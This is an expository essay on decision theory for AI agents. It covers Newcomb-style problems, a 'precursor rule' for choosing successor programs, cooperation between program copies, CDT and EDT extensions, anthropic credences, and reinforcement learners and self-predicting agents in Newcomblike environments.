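Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested that an agent could avoid the problem by differing slightly from the simulated one. In one example, two programs called Alice and Bob are identical except for a comment giving the program's name. Omega announces that it simulated Alice. If Alice is playing, its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes one box. Bob sees that the simulated program has a different comment, predicts that Alice takes one box, and takes both boxes, getting $1,001,000.

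Programs that treat every difference as important may stop cooperating with near-copies of themselves. CliqueBot, an extreme case, cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if the other program's code is identical to its own. LaVictoire (2014) describes research on games where players submit programs that can read each other's code. In such a game, two players who both submit CliqueBot are in a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, each gets 3, and a player who switched to another program would get at most 1. But if one CliqueBot's code had a single extra comment, the two would defect against each other.

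*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other's behaviour. They can cooperate without identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

Alice and Bob can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each sees a program that differs from itself only in a comment, so they are in the same position and reach the same answer. In the box game their positions differ, because the simulated Alice sees its own code while Bob sees another program's.

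This doesn't protect every version of the theory, since Omega can simulate whichever version is playing. Omega can also withhold the code and announce only that it simulated some TDT agent, in which case Bob can't rule out being that agent. If the simulated choice follows Bob's own with probability s, taking one box gains Bob $1,000,000 × s on average and costs it $1,000, so Bob should take one box if s is above 0.1%.

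### Choosing the successor that the precursor would want

*Identity and quining in UDT* traces the problem to how UDT agents locate themselves, which is by searching the world for places that run their source code. An agent can refer to its own code by quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce a description of itself. The agent then treats every match as a place where its decision takes effect, however the match came about. But a programmer who builds an AI knows where it is, for example inside a particular robot, and has no obvious reason to let it identify with anything else that runs the same code. Humans also seem to make decisions without access to any source code, so it isn't clear how they could follow a theory that requires it.

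The post proposes that agents should also use information about their origin. It calls the agent making the choice the successor, and whoever wrote that agent the precursor. The precursor could be a human programmer or the same agent before its latest rewrite. The successor should do what the precursor would have wanted. The precursor wants a successor that takes both boxes in the anti-Newcomb problem, where Omega simulates a UDT agent whatever the precursor writes, but one that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where Omega simulates the successor itself.

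The table compares this "precursor rule" with CDT and UDT. In the last column, Omega fills the second box by simulating an agent that follows the precursor rule.

| Player | Omega simulates the player | Omega simulates a UDT agent | Omega simulates a precursor-rule agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Precursor rule | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

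The precursor rule does at least as well as the others in every column, but one reader objected to its result in the last column. If agents that follow the rule took one box there, the simulated agent would too, and the rule's followers would get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The post's author replied that the precursor can't change what Omega's simulated agent does. If that agent takes both boxes, the second box will be empty, and no other successor would get more than $1,000. The reader thought this reply took the rule's answer as given. Both are right about the arithmetic, but the author is comparing programs that someone could build for a given game, while the reader is comparing rules that Omega might simulate.

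### From a simple formula to a usable one

UDT chooses the policy f that maximises this quantity, where U is utility:

E[U | this agent's code computes f]

The simplest version of the precursor rule replaces the agent's code with whatever the precursor wrote:

E[U | the precursor's successor computes f]

The expectation covers uncertainty about logic as well as about the world. An agent may have a program's code but not know what the program will output, because the agent hasn't had time to run it.

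This second formula removes the need for quining, but it can bring back the unwanted correlation. Suppose that both the successor and Omega's simulated agent use it, and that Omega never runs the precursor. According to the post, the successor should take both boxes. But the successor may lack the computing power to be sure what the precursor wrote, and may suspect that the precursor wrote an agent that uses this same formula. If it then supposes that the precursor's successor takes one box, that is evidence that Omega's simulated agent does too. With some settings, the successor therefore takes one box.

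The next formula has the successor imagine that the precursor wrote a lookup table, which is just a list of inputs with an output for each:

E[U | the precursor writes a lookup table for f]

A lookup table doesn't reason, so supposing that it lists "one box" gives no evidence about how Omega's simulated agent reasons. But the table needs a row for every possible input, which means more than 10³⁰ rows for inputs of only 100 bits.

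The post therefore lets the successor consider programs instead of tables. The best program might carry out the same search, which could create an endless loop, so the successor has a time limit. It spends part of its time choosing a program and the rest running that program on the input it received. This is still inefficient, because the successor ignores its actual input while it searches. Considering only that input would be faster, but the agent would then fail in problems where its responses to other inputs matter, such as Dai's numbered copies. The last formula in the post tries to avoid this failure by reintroducing quining, in the hope that versions of the successor with different inputs will take each other into account.

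Wei Dai pointed out another difficulty. A successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn exactly what it wrote. The successor would then have to work out what would have happened if the precursor had written something else, while knowing that it hadn't. The post's author suggested calculating the expectation with only as much computing power as the precursor had. FDT faces a similar difficulty. The precursor rule also needs a description of the precursor, and the author accepts that a human programmer can't realistically write a formal model of herself into an AI.

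### Which copies would it cooperate with?

One reader objected that an agent which ignores matching code would fail to cooperate with its copies. The author replied that it depends on where the copy came from. With the usual payoffs, the precursor would compare these possibilities:

| Where the other copy came from | If the successor cooperates | If the successor defects | What the precursor prefers |
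|---|---|---|---|
| Omega copied the successor | 3 | 1 | Cooperation |
| Omega copied the precursor, and its copy wrote the other agent | 3 | 1 | Cooperation |
| The code matches by coincidence, and the other cooperates with probability q | 3q | 1 + 4q | Defection |

A successor written by a CDT agent would defect in the second case, because it ignores correlations that arose before its code was written. The precursor rule takes those correlations into account, so if two precursors are in the same position and reason alike, supposing that one writes a cooperative program implies that the other does too.

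Under the precursor rule, two agents whose code matches by coincidence defect and get 1 each, whereas two UDT agents cooperate and get 3 each. Each precursor still prefers to write an agent that defects, because it treats the other agent's choice as independent of the code it writes.

Dai compared this to an older problem. Suppose nine in ten of the agents in the universe are UDT agents, the rest always defect, and everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma against a random opponent. If the UDT agents can't tell who they are playing, cooperating gets each of them 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. If they all defected, each would get 1. But someone whose decisions have no connection with theirs could build a defector, which would get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 on average. Humans aren't UDT agents, so they might do better to build something other than a UDT agent.

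Dai had in mind an AI built by humans that meets one built by aliens, where each side must decide whether to build up arms. If both AIs follow the precursor rule, the better choice depends on how strongly the human designers' decisions correlate with the alien designers'. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better if the probability that their decisions match is above 5/7. It seems unlikely that anyone could estimate that probability well.

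### Are these problems fair?

Any decision theory does badly in a world designed to punish agents that use it. One reader of *Identity and quining in UDT* imagined a world where a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a particular algorithm, before it can act. *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives a similar example, in which Omega leaves the second box empty if it detects that the player is running TDT. A TDT agent can do nothing about this, so its low payoff doesn't measure how well it chooses.

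Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if its payoffs depend only on what the agent decides or would decide, not on how its code reaches the decision. The proton beam fails this test. The anti-Newcomb problem seems to pass it, because Omega's simulation is the same for everyone. Since the simulated UDT agent takes one box, anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000.

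But no choice open to a UDT agent would get it the extra $1,000. If its code led it to take both boxes, the simulated agent would take both too, and the UDT agent would get only $1,000. Some readers thought this made the problem unfair, because every other player knows that it is not the agent in the simulation. Defenders of CDT say something similar about Newcomb's problem. Schwarz, for example, holds that faring worse there doesn't make a choice irrational. But a CDT agent could get the million in Newcomb's problem by being disposed to take one box, while no disposition would get a UDT agent $1,001,000 here.

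In another variant, an agent can earn less than a rival without making a mistake. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. A TDT player takes one box and gets $1,000,000 half the time, an average of $500,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and averages $501,000. But if the TDT agent also took both, the second box would always be empty, and either player would get $1,000. One reader described the CDT agent's choice as a mistake that happens to cost it less. For either agent, a policy of taking one box is worth $499,000 more on average than a policy of taking both, whatever the other does.

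### Penalties for matching a theory's choice

A theory can be bound to do badly even in a decision-determined problem. Suppose Omega simulates an agent that follows some theory, XDT, and fines the player for making the same choice as the simulated agent. The fine doesn't depend on the player's code. If XDT is deterministic, XDT agents always pay, while anyone who can predict XDT's choice can avoid the fine. Omega could do this with any theory, so no deterministic theory can do best in every decision-determined problem.

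*Identity and quining in UDT* replies that XDT agents could randomise. If each picks one of ten options with equal probability, using bits independent of the simulation's, all players, XDT or not, will pay the fine 10% of the time, because nobody can predict the simulated agent's choice. This reply doesn't work for drnickbone's ten boxes, where Omega responds to the agent's probabilities and breaks ties in a way that other players can predict. It would work if Omega fined each choice in proportion to how likely XDT was to make it, since every option would then carry the same fine.

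In a harder version, Omega copies the player, runs the copies many times, and records how often they choose each option. It does the same with XDT agents and fines the player if the two records are similar. An XDT agent can't avoid the fine by randomising in the usual way, because the simulated XDT agents will use the same probabilities.

To get around this, the author suggested that the precursor could give its agent a random "password" before Omega copies it. All the copies would have the password, but Omega couldn't read it. The copies could use it to pick one of ten options and choose that option every time. If the XDT agents that Omega simulates for comparison have an unrelated password, they will settle on the same option only one time in ten. Shared random bits help here because the copies have to act alike but differ from other agents that follow the same theory, whereas they were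 a disadvantage when two copies had to differ from each other.

One reader objected that hiding information from Omega defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The author answered that the aim was to find a theory that performs best on as wide a natural class of problems as possible. The author also said that the restricted class still includes Newcomb's problem. In that problem, Omega can run a copy that contains the password and see what it does. But if Omega could read the password, it could give the same one to the XDT agents it simulates, and the XDT player would match them again.

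### Should a chance match count?

In the problems so far, Omega decides whose code to simulate. In *Lucky Omega Problem*, a programmer sends Omega a program called Agent to play a prisoner's dilemma against X, a program that Omega picks at random from an enormous set. Omega truthfully tells the programmer's program whether X has the same code, but always tells X "yes". Agent hears "yes". Agent and any copy of it care only about the programmer's payoff, which is the payoff of the program that was sent. Should Agent cooperate?

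Agent doesn't know whether it is X or the program that the programmer sent. If Agent knows that the programmer sent Agent, the two roles are equally likely, because whenever X has the same code there is one Agent in each role, and both hear "yes". The post argues that Agent is almost certainly X, because X always hears "yes" and the other program almost never does, but X rarely has Agent's code.

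CDT recommends cooperating anyway. Let q be the probability that the other program cooperates. With the usual payoffs, cooperating adds 4 − q to the programmer's payoff if Agent is X, and subtracts 1 + q if Agent is the program the programmer sent. The average gain is (3 − 2q)/2, which is positive for every q. FDT also recommends cooperating, because both programs will choose alike, and the programmer gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

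Yet the programmer would have done better to send a program that always defects. If X turned out to be Agent, X would hear "yes" and cooperate, and the defector would earn 5. Against any other X, Agent hears "no" and defects, so it does no better than the defector. The post concludes that UDT tells Agent to defect, because that is what the best program in its place would do. This is the precursor rule under another name. A UDT agent that finds itself by its source code may cooperate, because it supposes something different:

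| Supposition, when X has Agent's code | Programmer gets |
|---|---|
| Agent's code outputs "cooperate" after "yes" | 3 |
| Agent's code outputs "defect" after "yes" | 1 |
| The programmer sent a defector instead, and X still cooperates | 5 |

Whether Agent should update on hearing "yes" isn't the main source of the disagreement, though one reader thought the answer depended on it and saw no objective way to settle it. Suppose the set contains N equally likely programs, and no other program's choice depends on Agent's. Before Agent hears anything, cooperating after "yes" is worth 2/N more than defecting if Agent supposes that its code's output changes wherever it runs, and 2/N less if Agent supposes that the programmer had sent a defector. Updating on "yes" multiplies both differences by N, so the better option stays the same under either supposition.

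Other programs in the set may also depend on Agent's reasoning. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, an earlier version of the puzzle, Omega fills the second box according to what a randomly chosen program does when it meets itself. A reader considered a set of two programs, b and c. When they meet their own code, one takes one box and the other takes both; otherwise, they both take both boxes. If b takes one box against itself, it gets $1,000,000 when Omega picks b and $1,000 when Omega picks c, an average of $500,500. If b takes both boxes against itself, c takes one against itself. Then b gets $1,000 when Omega picks b and $1,001,000 when Omega picks c, an average of $501,000. The reader concluded that b should take both, because taking one box doesn't increase the number of programs that take one box.

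The same reasoning applies to Lucky Omega. Let m be the probability that Omega picks Agent itself, and k the probability that it picks a contrarian, a program that always does the opposite of what Agent does after "yes". Let e be the probability that it picks a program with different code that reasons as Agent does. When X is one of these other programs, Agent hears "no" and defects, so the programmer gets 5 if X cooperates and 1 if it doesn't. Judged from before Omega's pick, cooperating after "yes" therefore changes the programmer's expected payoff by:

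2m + 4e − 4k

Cooperating is better unless contrarians are common. *Lucky Omega Problem* specifies that Omega strongly prefers simple programs and that the programmer has made Agent's code very short. A contrarian would probably need Agent's code plus an instruction to reverse the answer, so Omega would pick it less often than Agent. If Omega instead chose evenly among all programs, contrarians might be about as common as programs that reason like Agent, and the result would be hard to predict.

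A chance match should therefore usually matter to Agent once it is running, because Agent can't choose differently from a program with the same code. Defecting after "yes" is also harder to defend than paying the Counterfactual Mugger, because a policy of paying loses after one outcome of the coin toss but gains after the other. If contrarians are rare, defecting here brings no similar gain. The programmer, however, should send a defector, because what the programmer sends doesn't affect which program Omega picks or what that program does.

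## How do formal models treat an agent that starts out correlated with its surroundings?

The programmer in the Lucky Omega problem can treat the rest of the world as fixed, because nothing in it depends on which program the programmer sends. Most formal models of decision-making put the agent in a similar position. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent observes, including any reward), and the cycle repeats. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call this model dualistic in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. It assumes that the agent affects the environment only through its actions.

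That is accurate for a program that plays chess. It is false for an agent with a copy, because the environment already contains the agent's code before the agent has done anything. The usual model requires a probability for each percept given each action, and values an action a at

Σ P_a(e) u(e), summed over the percepts e.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the modeler has to specify the probability that the other copy cooperates if this copy cooperates, and the probability that it cooperates if this copy defects. CDT uses the same probability in both cases, while EDT uses 1 and 0 for perfect copies. The expected utility formula works with either choice and provides no reason to prefer one.

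Attempts to improve on this model differ in what they try to optimise. A theory of the best action takes the agent as given and evaluates what it could do now. A theory of the best policy lets the environment respond to the agent's whole policy, as Omega does in Newcomb's problem. A theory of the best agent lets the outcome depend on anything about the program, including how it reasons and who can read its code. The precursor proposal is a theory of the best agent, since it considers which program someone would have wanted to write. Theories of the best action are the easiest to formalise and theories of the best agent the hardest, so most of the theorems concern actions and policies.

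### A hidden state behind the action and the outcome

Everitt and colleagues add a hidden state s, which the agent cannot observe and which may influence both its action and what happens to it. The probabilities factor as

P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a).

CDT and EDT then differ in a single term. To predict an action's outcome, EDT weights the hidden states by P(s | a), so the action counts as evidence about them. CDT weights them by P(s), because the action doesn't cause them.

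Suppose two copies run the same code but don't know what it is like. It is equally likely to be a cooperative kind, which cooperates 90% of the time, or an uncooperative kind, which cooperates 10% of the time. Each copy randomises independently. If a copy cooperates, the code is 90% likely to be the cooperative kind, so the other copy cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it defects, that probability is 18%. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the options are worth:

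| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 | 1 + 4 × 0.18 = 1.72 |
| CDT | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 |

The agent's model must give every action a nonzero probability in every hidden state. This avoids the division by zero that arises when an agent is certain of its own choice.

CDT's advice depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. A model with only one hidden state can give the same observable probabilities if the environment cooperates 82% of the time when the agent cooperates and 18% of the time when it defects. Everitt and colleagues point out that CDT and EDT agree in such a model, so CDT would cooperate. A defender of CDT can reply that this model gets the causation wrong. But it fits the same data, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

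Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs also ignore the logical connection between copies that run the same code. If both copies know exactly which code they run, there is only one possible hidden state, so an action is no longer evidence about it. The copies may still not have worked out what the code will output. FDT and UDT try to use the logical connection between those outputs.

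### Two ways to extend EDT over time

When an agent acts repeatedly, EDT can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues call the first version action-evidential and the second policy-evidential. They prove that CDT extends to repeated action in only one way, because intervening on a future action provides no evidence about the present.

One example involves a parasite that infects half of all people and makes them fond of cats. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time, and uninfected people 20% of the time. Petting a kitten has a utility of 1, illness −10, and seeing a doctor −4. Seeing a doctor removes the risk of illness. People who skip the doctor always meet a kitten if they are uninfected, but only 20% of the time if they are infected. As in the smoking lesion problem, EDT agents don't pet kittens, because petting would be evidence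 of infection.

An action-evidential agent deciding whether to skip the doctor expects a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, which would mean it was infected. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, its chance of being infected is 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent pays 4 for the doctor. A policy-evidential agent takes into account from the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten. This lowers its probability of infection from 50% to about 35% and raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so it skips the doctor.

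That second figure depends on a technicality. The model requires an action at every step, so someone who meets no kitten still makes a choice, though it has no effect. The policy specifies this choice too, and the calculation gives it a probability of one half. Without this choice, adopting the policy would rule out only people who meet a kitten and pet it, slightly more of whom are healthy than infected. Skipping the doctor would then be worth about −5.1, and both agents would go to the doctor. The example shows that the two versions can disagree, but it is weak evidence about how they would disagree in a more natural model.

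Policy-evidential EDT also differs from UDT, although both evaluate policies. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Before the agent looks, the policy "look, then take one box whatever is there" has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But the policy-evidential agent re-evaluates its options after each observation and would take both boxes once it had looked. It therefore avoids looking, like the EDT agent that pays $1 to keep the contents hidden. A UDT agent could look and still take one box, because it follows the policy it chose before observing anything.

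The CDT agent has a different difficulty, in that it will pay to constrain its later self even though the two share the same goals and code. Everitt and colleagues offer it a contract that costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. If the agent can sign before the prediction is made, it values signing at $700,000. It values refusing at $501,000 if it thinks the closed box would then be equally likely to be full or empty, so it signs.

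*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, addresses this kind of problem by studying when agents keep their properties over time. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to constrain a successor if it expects the successor's policy to do at least as well as any alternative it could install. A CDT agent choosing before the prediction does not expect this of its successor, and neither does an EDT agent whose successor will see inside the box.

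### Can CDT follow the best policy by doubting who it is?

A CDT agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem without changing how it evaluates actions, if it changes its beliefs about itself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that Omega might predict the agent by simulating it, so the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes Omega to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. At even odds, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average, and it is better at any credence above about 0.1% in being the simulation.

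This assumes that a simulated agent cares about the money the real agent will receive, because a simulation that cared only about its own future would have no reason to help. Cooper and colleagues assume a single utility function for the whole problem, which avoids conflict between selfish copies.

The same method works in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a copy thinks it is equally likely to be choosing its own button or to be a simulation that determines the other copy's button, and in both cases it counts only the first copy's payoff. The calculation is the same as in the Lucky Omega problem. If the copy's policy is to cooperate with probability q, cooperating gains it (3 − 2q)/2 on average, so the CDT agent cooperates.

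That number is half the slope of 1 + 3q − q², the expected payoff when both copies cooperate with probability q. Cooper and colleagues build on a 1997 result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that explains the connection. With suitable credences, a CDT agent's expected gain from an action is proportional to how much the policy's expected payoff would rise if the agent chose that action slightly more often. No small change improves the best policy, so the CDT agent has no reason to depart from it.

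The suitable credences generalize the thirder's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. An agent should divide its credence among positions in proportion to the number of agents it expects to occupy them. For example, a predictor might toss a coin, fill the box at random after heads and simulate the agent after tails, which would make it right 75% of the time. A real agent exists after either result, but a simulated one exists only after tails. A thirder therefore assigns a credence of 1/3 to being simulated, while a halfer assigns 1/4. Both would take one box here, but the general result relies on the thirder's method.

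### The best policy is not the only one CDT accepts

Cooper and colleagues also consider relatives who are similar but not identical. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora. The experimenters wake Theodora twice and erase her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

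1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is the probability we would get if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each waking, then did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over the two wakings there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. A CDT agent with these beliefs finds three policies acceptable:

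| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these is her best available policy, and the one with p at about 0.36 is the worst. An agent who expects to follow the worst policy sees no causal advantage in either button, so she has no reason to change. The theorem guarantees that a CDT agent will accept the best policy, but she may not find it.

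The credences aren't unique either. In a variant where medication sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, one method Cooper and colleagues describe gives her a credence of 1/3 in being herself, and another gives her 1/6. They prove that both methods accept the same policies. This fits Adlam's view that self-locating credences reflect how much weight an agent gives to different positions, not a further fact.

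It also helps explain a stranger feature of the proposal. When the twins wear differently coloured shoes, CDT recommends cooperation only if a twin gives some credence to being the other twin, despite seeing the colour of her own shoes. Cooper and colleagues allow this. Similarly, the guard in the guard-inmate dilemma would have to believe it might be determining the inmate's choice, even though its note says "guard". Such a credence is hard to accept as a belief about where one is, though it is harmless as a weight in a calculation.

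### Where modified beliefs stop working

These results require the other agents' behaviour to depend smoothly on the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that without this condition, no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs will always make the best policy acceptable to CDT. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its action makes that copy more likely to act in the same way, and gives no credence to positions that cannot occur.

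In a version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors, a CDT agent departs from the best policy however it divides its credence between making the real choice and determining one of the predictions. Each predictor examines the agent's policy and predicts one box only if the agent is certain to take one box. The closed box is empty only if both predict that the agent will take both boxes. The best policy is to take one box with certainty, which yields $1,000,000. But if the agent expects to follow this policy, changing one prediction can't empty the box, because the other predictor will still predict one box. The agent's choice therefore matters only if it is the real one, in which case taking both boxes gains $1,000.

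If each predictor instead simulated the agent once, a small chance of taking both boxes would only slightly affect the predictions. The best policy would then be to take both boxes about one time in 2,000, and an agent following CDT could accept that policy.

The copies must also randomise independently. In Richter's button game, two copies that share all their random bits do best by always pushing, which gets them 10 each. But a CDT agent that is certain the other copy will push can get 100 by not pushing. Both copies receive the same amount in every outcome, so the agent's beliefs about which copy it is make no difference. With independent randomness, the best policy is the mixture that Harper defended, which a CDT agent can accept.

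### What an agent learns by trial and error

An agent might not use a decision theory at all. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the reward from each action, usually choose the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions.

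A practical example is a self-driving car whose developers choose at random each morning whether it will drive cautiously or aggressively that day. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and caution looks worthwhile because it prevents accidents. But if every car of this type drives cautiously, people learn that they can cut in front of them. The experiment measures the effect of driving cautiously for a day, but not the effect of being known to drive cautiously.

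In one version of Newcomb's problem, the environment fills the closed box with probability q, where q is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. Taking one box earns 10 if the closed box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both earns 15 or 5. So under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one. But the policy itself earns 5 + 5q on average, so always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on taking both.

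Bell and colleagues prove in general that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable, in Harper's sense, if no other action looks better to an agent that expects to follow it. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is always to defect, so a learner could play against its own copy indefinitely without ever settling on cooperation.

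The reason is that each copy experiments separately. When one tries defecting, the other usually carries on as before, so the learner finds that defecting earns more. If the copies shared their random bits and their learning history, every experiment would happen in both at once. Cooperation would always earn 3 and defection 1, and the learner would cooperate. Similarly, Bell and colleagues note that ordinary learning methods apply to Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy. In their own version, the predictor foresees only the probability of each choice. They consider this more realistic for AI, because someone who knows a program's source code may be able to predict its probabilities but not its pseudo-random choices.

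A learner that stops exploring may also get a good result. If it has settled on one box and never tries both again, it won't discover the apparent extra 5. This result is fragile because it depends on what the learner happened to be doing when it stopped exploring.

### When learning never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy, but a learner may never reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner almost always takes the action it rates highest and otherwise explores at random. It can't settle on an even mixture, so its policy never converges.

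Other learners make the probability of each action rise gradually with its estimated value, and in some problems they can settle on a mixture of actions. When Bell and colleagues made dying in Aleppo less bad than dying in Damascus, the best policy was to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In their simulations, a gradual learner found this policy reliably if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. Any small departure from that mixture pushes the learner further away, and the gradual learner almost surely never converges.

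Even when the policy keeps changing, the long-run share of each action may settle. Bell and colleagues show that if the shares do settle, all actions that keep a positive share must be equally good when the agent always takes them. In Richter's game, always pushing earns 10 and always refraining loses 1,000, so only one of the two can keep a positive share. That action can't be refraining, because a learner that tried pushing while its copy refrained would get 100 instead of −1,000. So if the shares settle and the learner explores evenly, it ends up pushing almost all the time, with occasional lapses that lead to losses.

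Bell and colleagues suspect that in some problems even the shares never settle. Their example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the agent, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They haven't proved this, but their simulated learners kept switching their favourite move, in cycles that grew longer over time.

### Agents that predict their own actions

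The learners above keep a value for each action but have no model of themselves. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent hypotheses about whole "universes". Each universe specifies how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does, including other agents. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. It chooses an action that maximises its expected reward, given what each action would tell it about which universe it is in.
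2. It observes what happens.
3. It updates its beliefs about universes on both the action and the observation.

The correlation between copies affects the agent's predictions because the agent updates on its own action, which a standard Bayesian agent does not do. In the earlier example with two kinds of code, each kind is a universe, and the copies' choices are independent within each universe. But when the agent considers cooperating, it becomes more confident that it is in the universe where both copies usually cooperate, so it expects the other copy to cooperate with probability 82%.

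For self-prediction to produce cooperation, the agent's initial beliefs must link its own policy to the behaviour of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs coupled, and prove that without the coupling the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, which defects in a twin dilemma.

They argue that coupling is natural, because a universe in which two agents run the same program takes less code to describe than one in which they run different programs. A prior that favours simple universes therefore gives more weight to those in which agents resemble one another. They also give practical reasons for similarity, such as several AI systems being built from the same base model. These are good reasons to expect some correlation, but they don't show that the other agent's choice will match with a probability above 5/7, which the payoffs used here require.

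The agents also follow action-evidential EDT. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it allows a way to cooperate that CDT doesn't, and partly because current AI models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't readily represent interventions. An agent with the same coupled beliefs that used CDT's "do" operator would hold its beliefs about universes fixed while comparing actions, so it would defect. The model therefore gives a precise account of how EDT agents cooperate and extends it to agents that learn, but it gives a defender of CDT no new reason to cooperate.

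### What self-predicting agents have to know already

The convergence results require a "grain of truth", meaning the agent must give some initial probability to the universe it is actually in. This condition is hard to meet because that universe contains the agent. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies the other might follow. The first agent's best response to its list may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes what the second agent expects, which may change the second agent's best response to one that is missing from the first agent's list. The lists therefore have to include the policies of agents that reason with those same lists. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such lists exist, using predictors that can, without contradiction, predict programs that use those same predictors. These agents are idealised, but they show that the requirement can be met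 in principle.

The other requirement is a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent never assigns zero probability to a possible history. Like the similar condition in Everitt and colleagues' model, it ensures that the agent can evaluate actions it doesn't expect to take.

When the conditions hold, the agent's predictions of itself and of others become accurate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games these agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs and those beliefs nearly match what happens. Ordinary Bayesian agents with a grain of truth instead come close to a Nash equilibrium, which would mean defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

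Accurate predictions can weaken the correlation that supports cooperation, so stable cooperation needs another basis. Once an agent is certain that both copies run the kind of code that cooperates 90% of the time, it learns nothing more about the other copy's choice from its own. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so the agent defects, which shows that it wasn't running that kind of code.

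Suppose both copies always cooperate, and each has become almost certain of this. A copy's expectations about defecting then depend on the few remaining hypotheses under which it might defect. Let x be the probability, under those hypotheses, that the other copy would defect too. Defecting has an expected value of x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 4x and cooperating has a value of 3, so the copy goes on cooperating only if x is above one half. Neither copy ever defects, so neither gets any evidence about x, and their cooperation continues to depend on the belief about x that they started with.

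That belief may well be true of exact copies that haven't diverged. But an agent could equally hold it about a stranger who would have cooperated anyway, and nothing the agent observed would correct the belief. Meulemans and colleagues therefore distinguish the subjective equilibrium from an objective one, in which agents respond to the actual similarities between them. They prove that agents approach the objective equilibrium only under additional conditions.

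The agent's initial beliefs also help determine which universe it is in, because they affect what it does. Meulemans and colleagues note that changing the prior or the planning method changes the true universe. A designer therefore can't choose the prior just by asking which universe is most likely. If the same program will run in both copies, copies with coupled beliefs and a high enough x can keep earning 3 each, whereas copies with uncoupled beliefs earn 1 each. If the designer controls only one copy and the other will cooperate regardless, the program with uncoupled beliefs earns 5.
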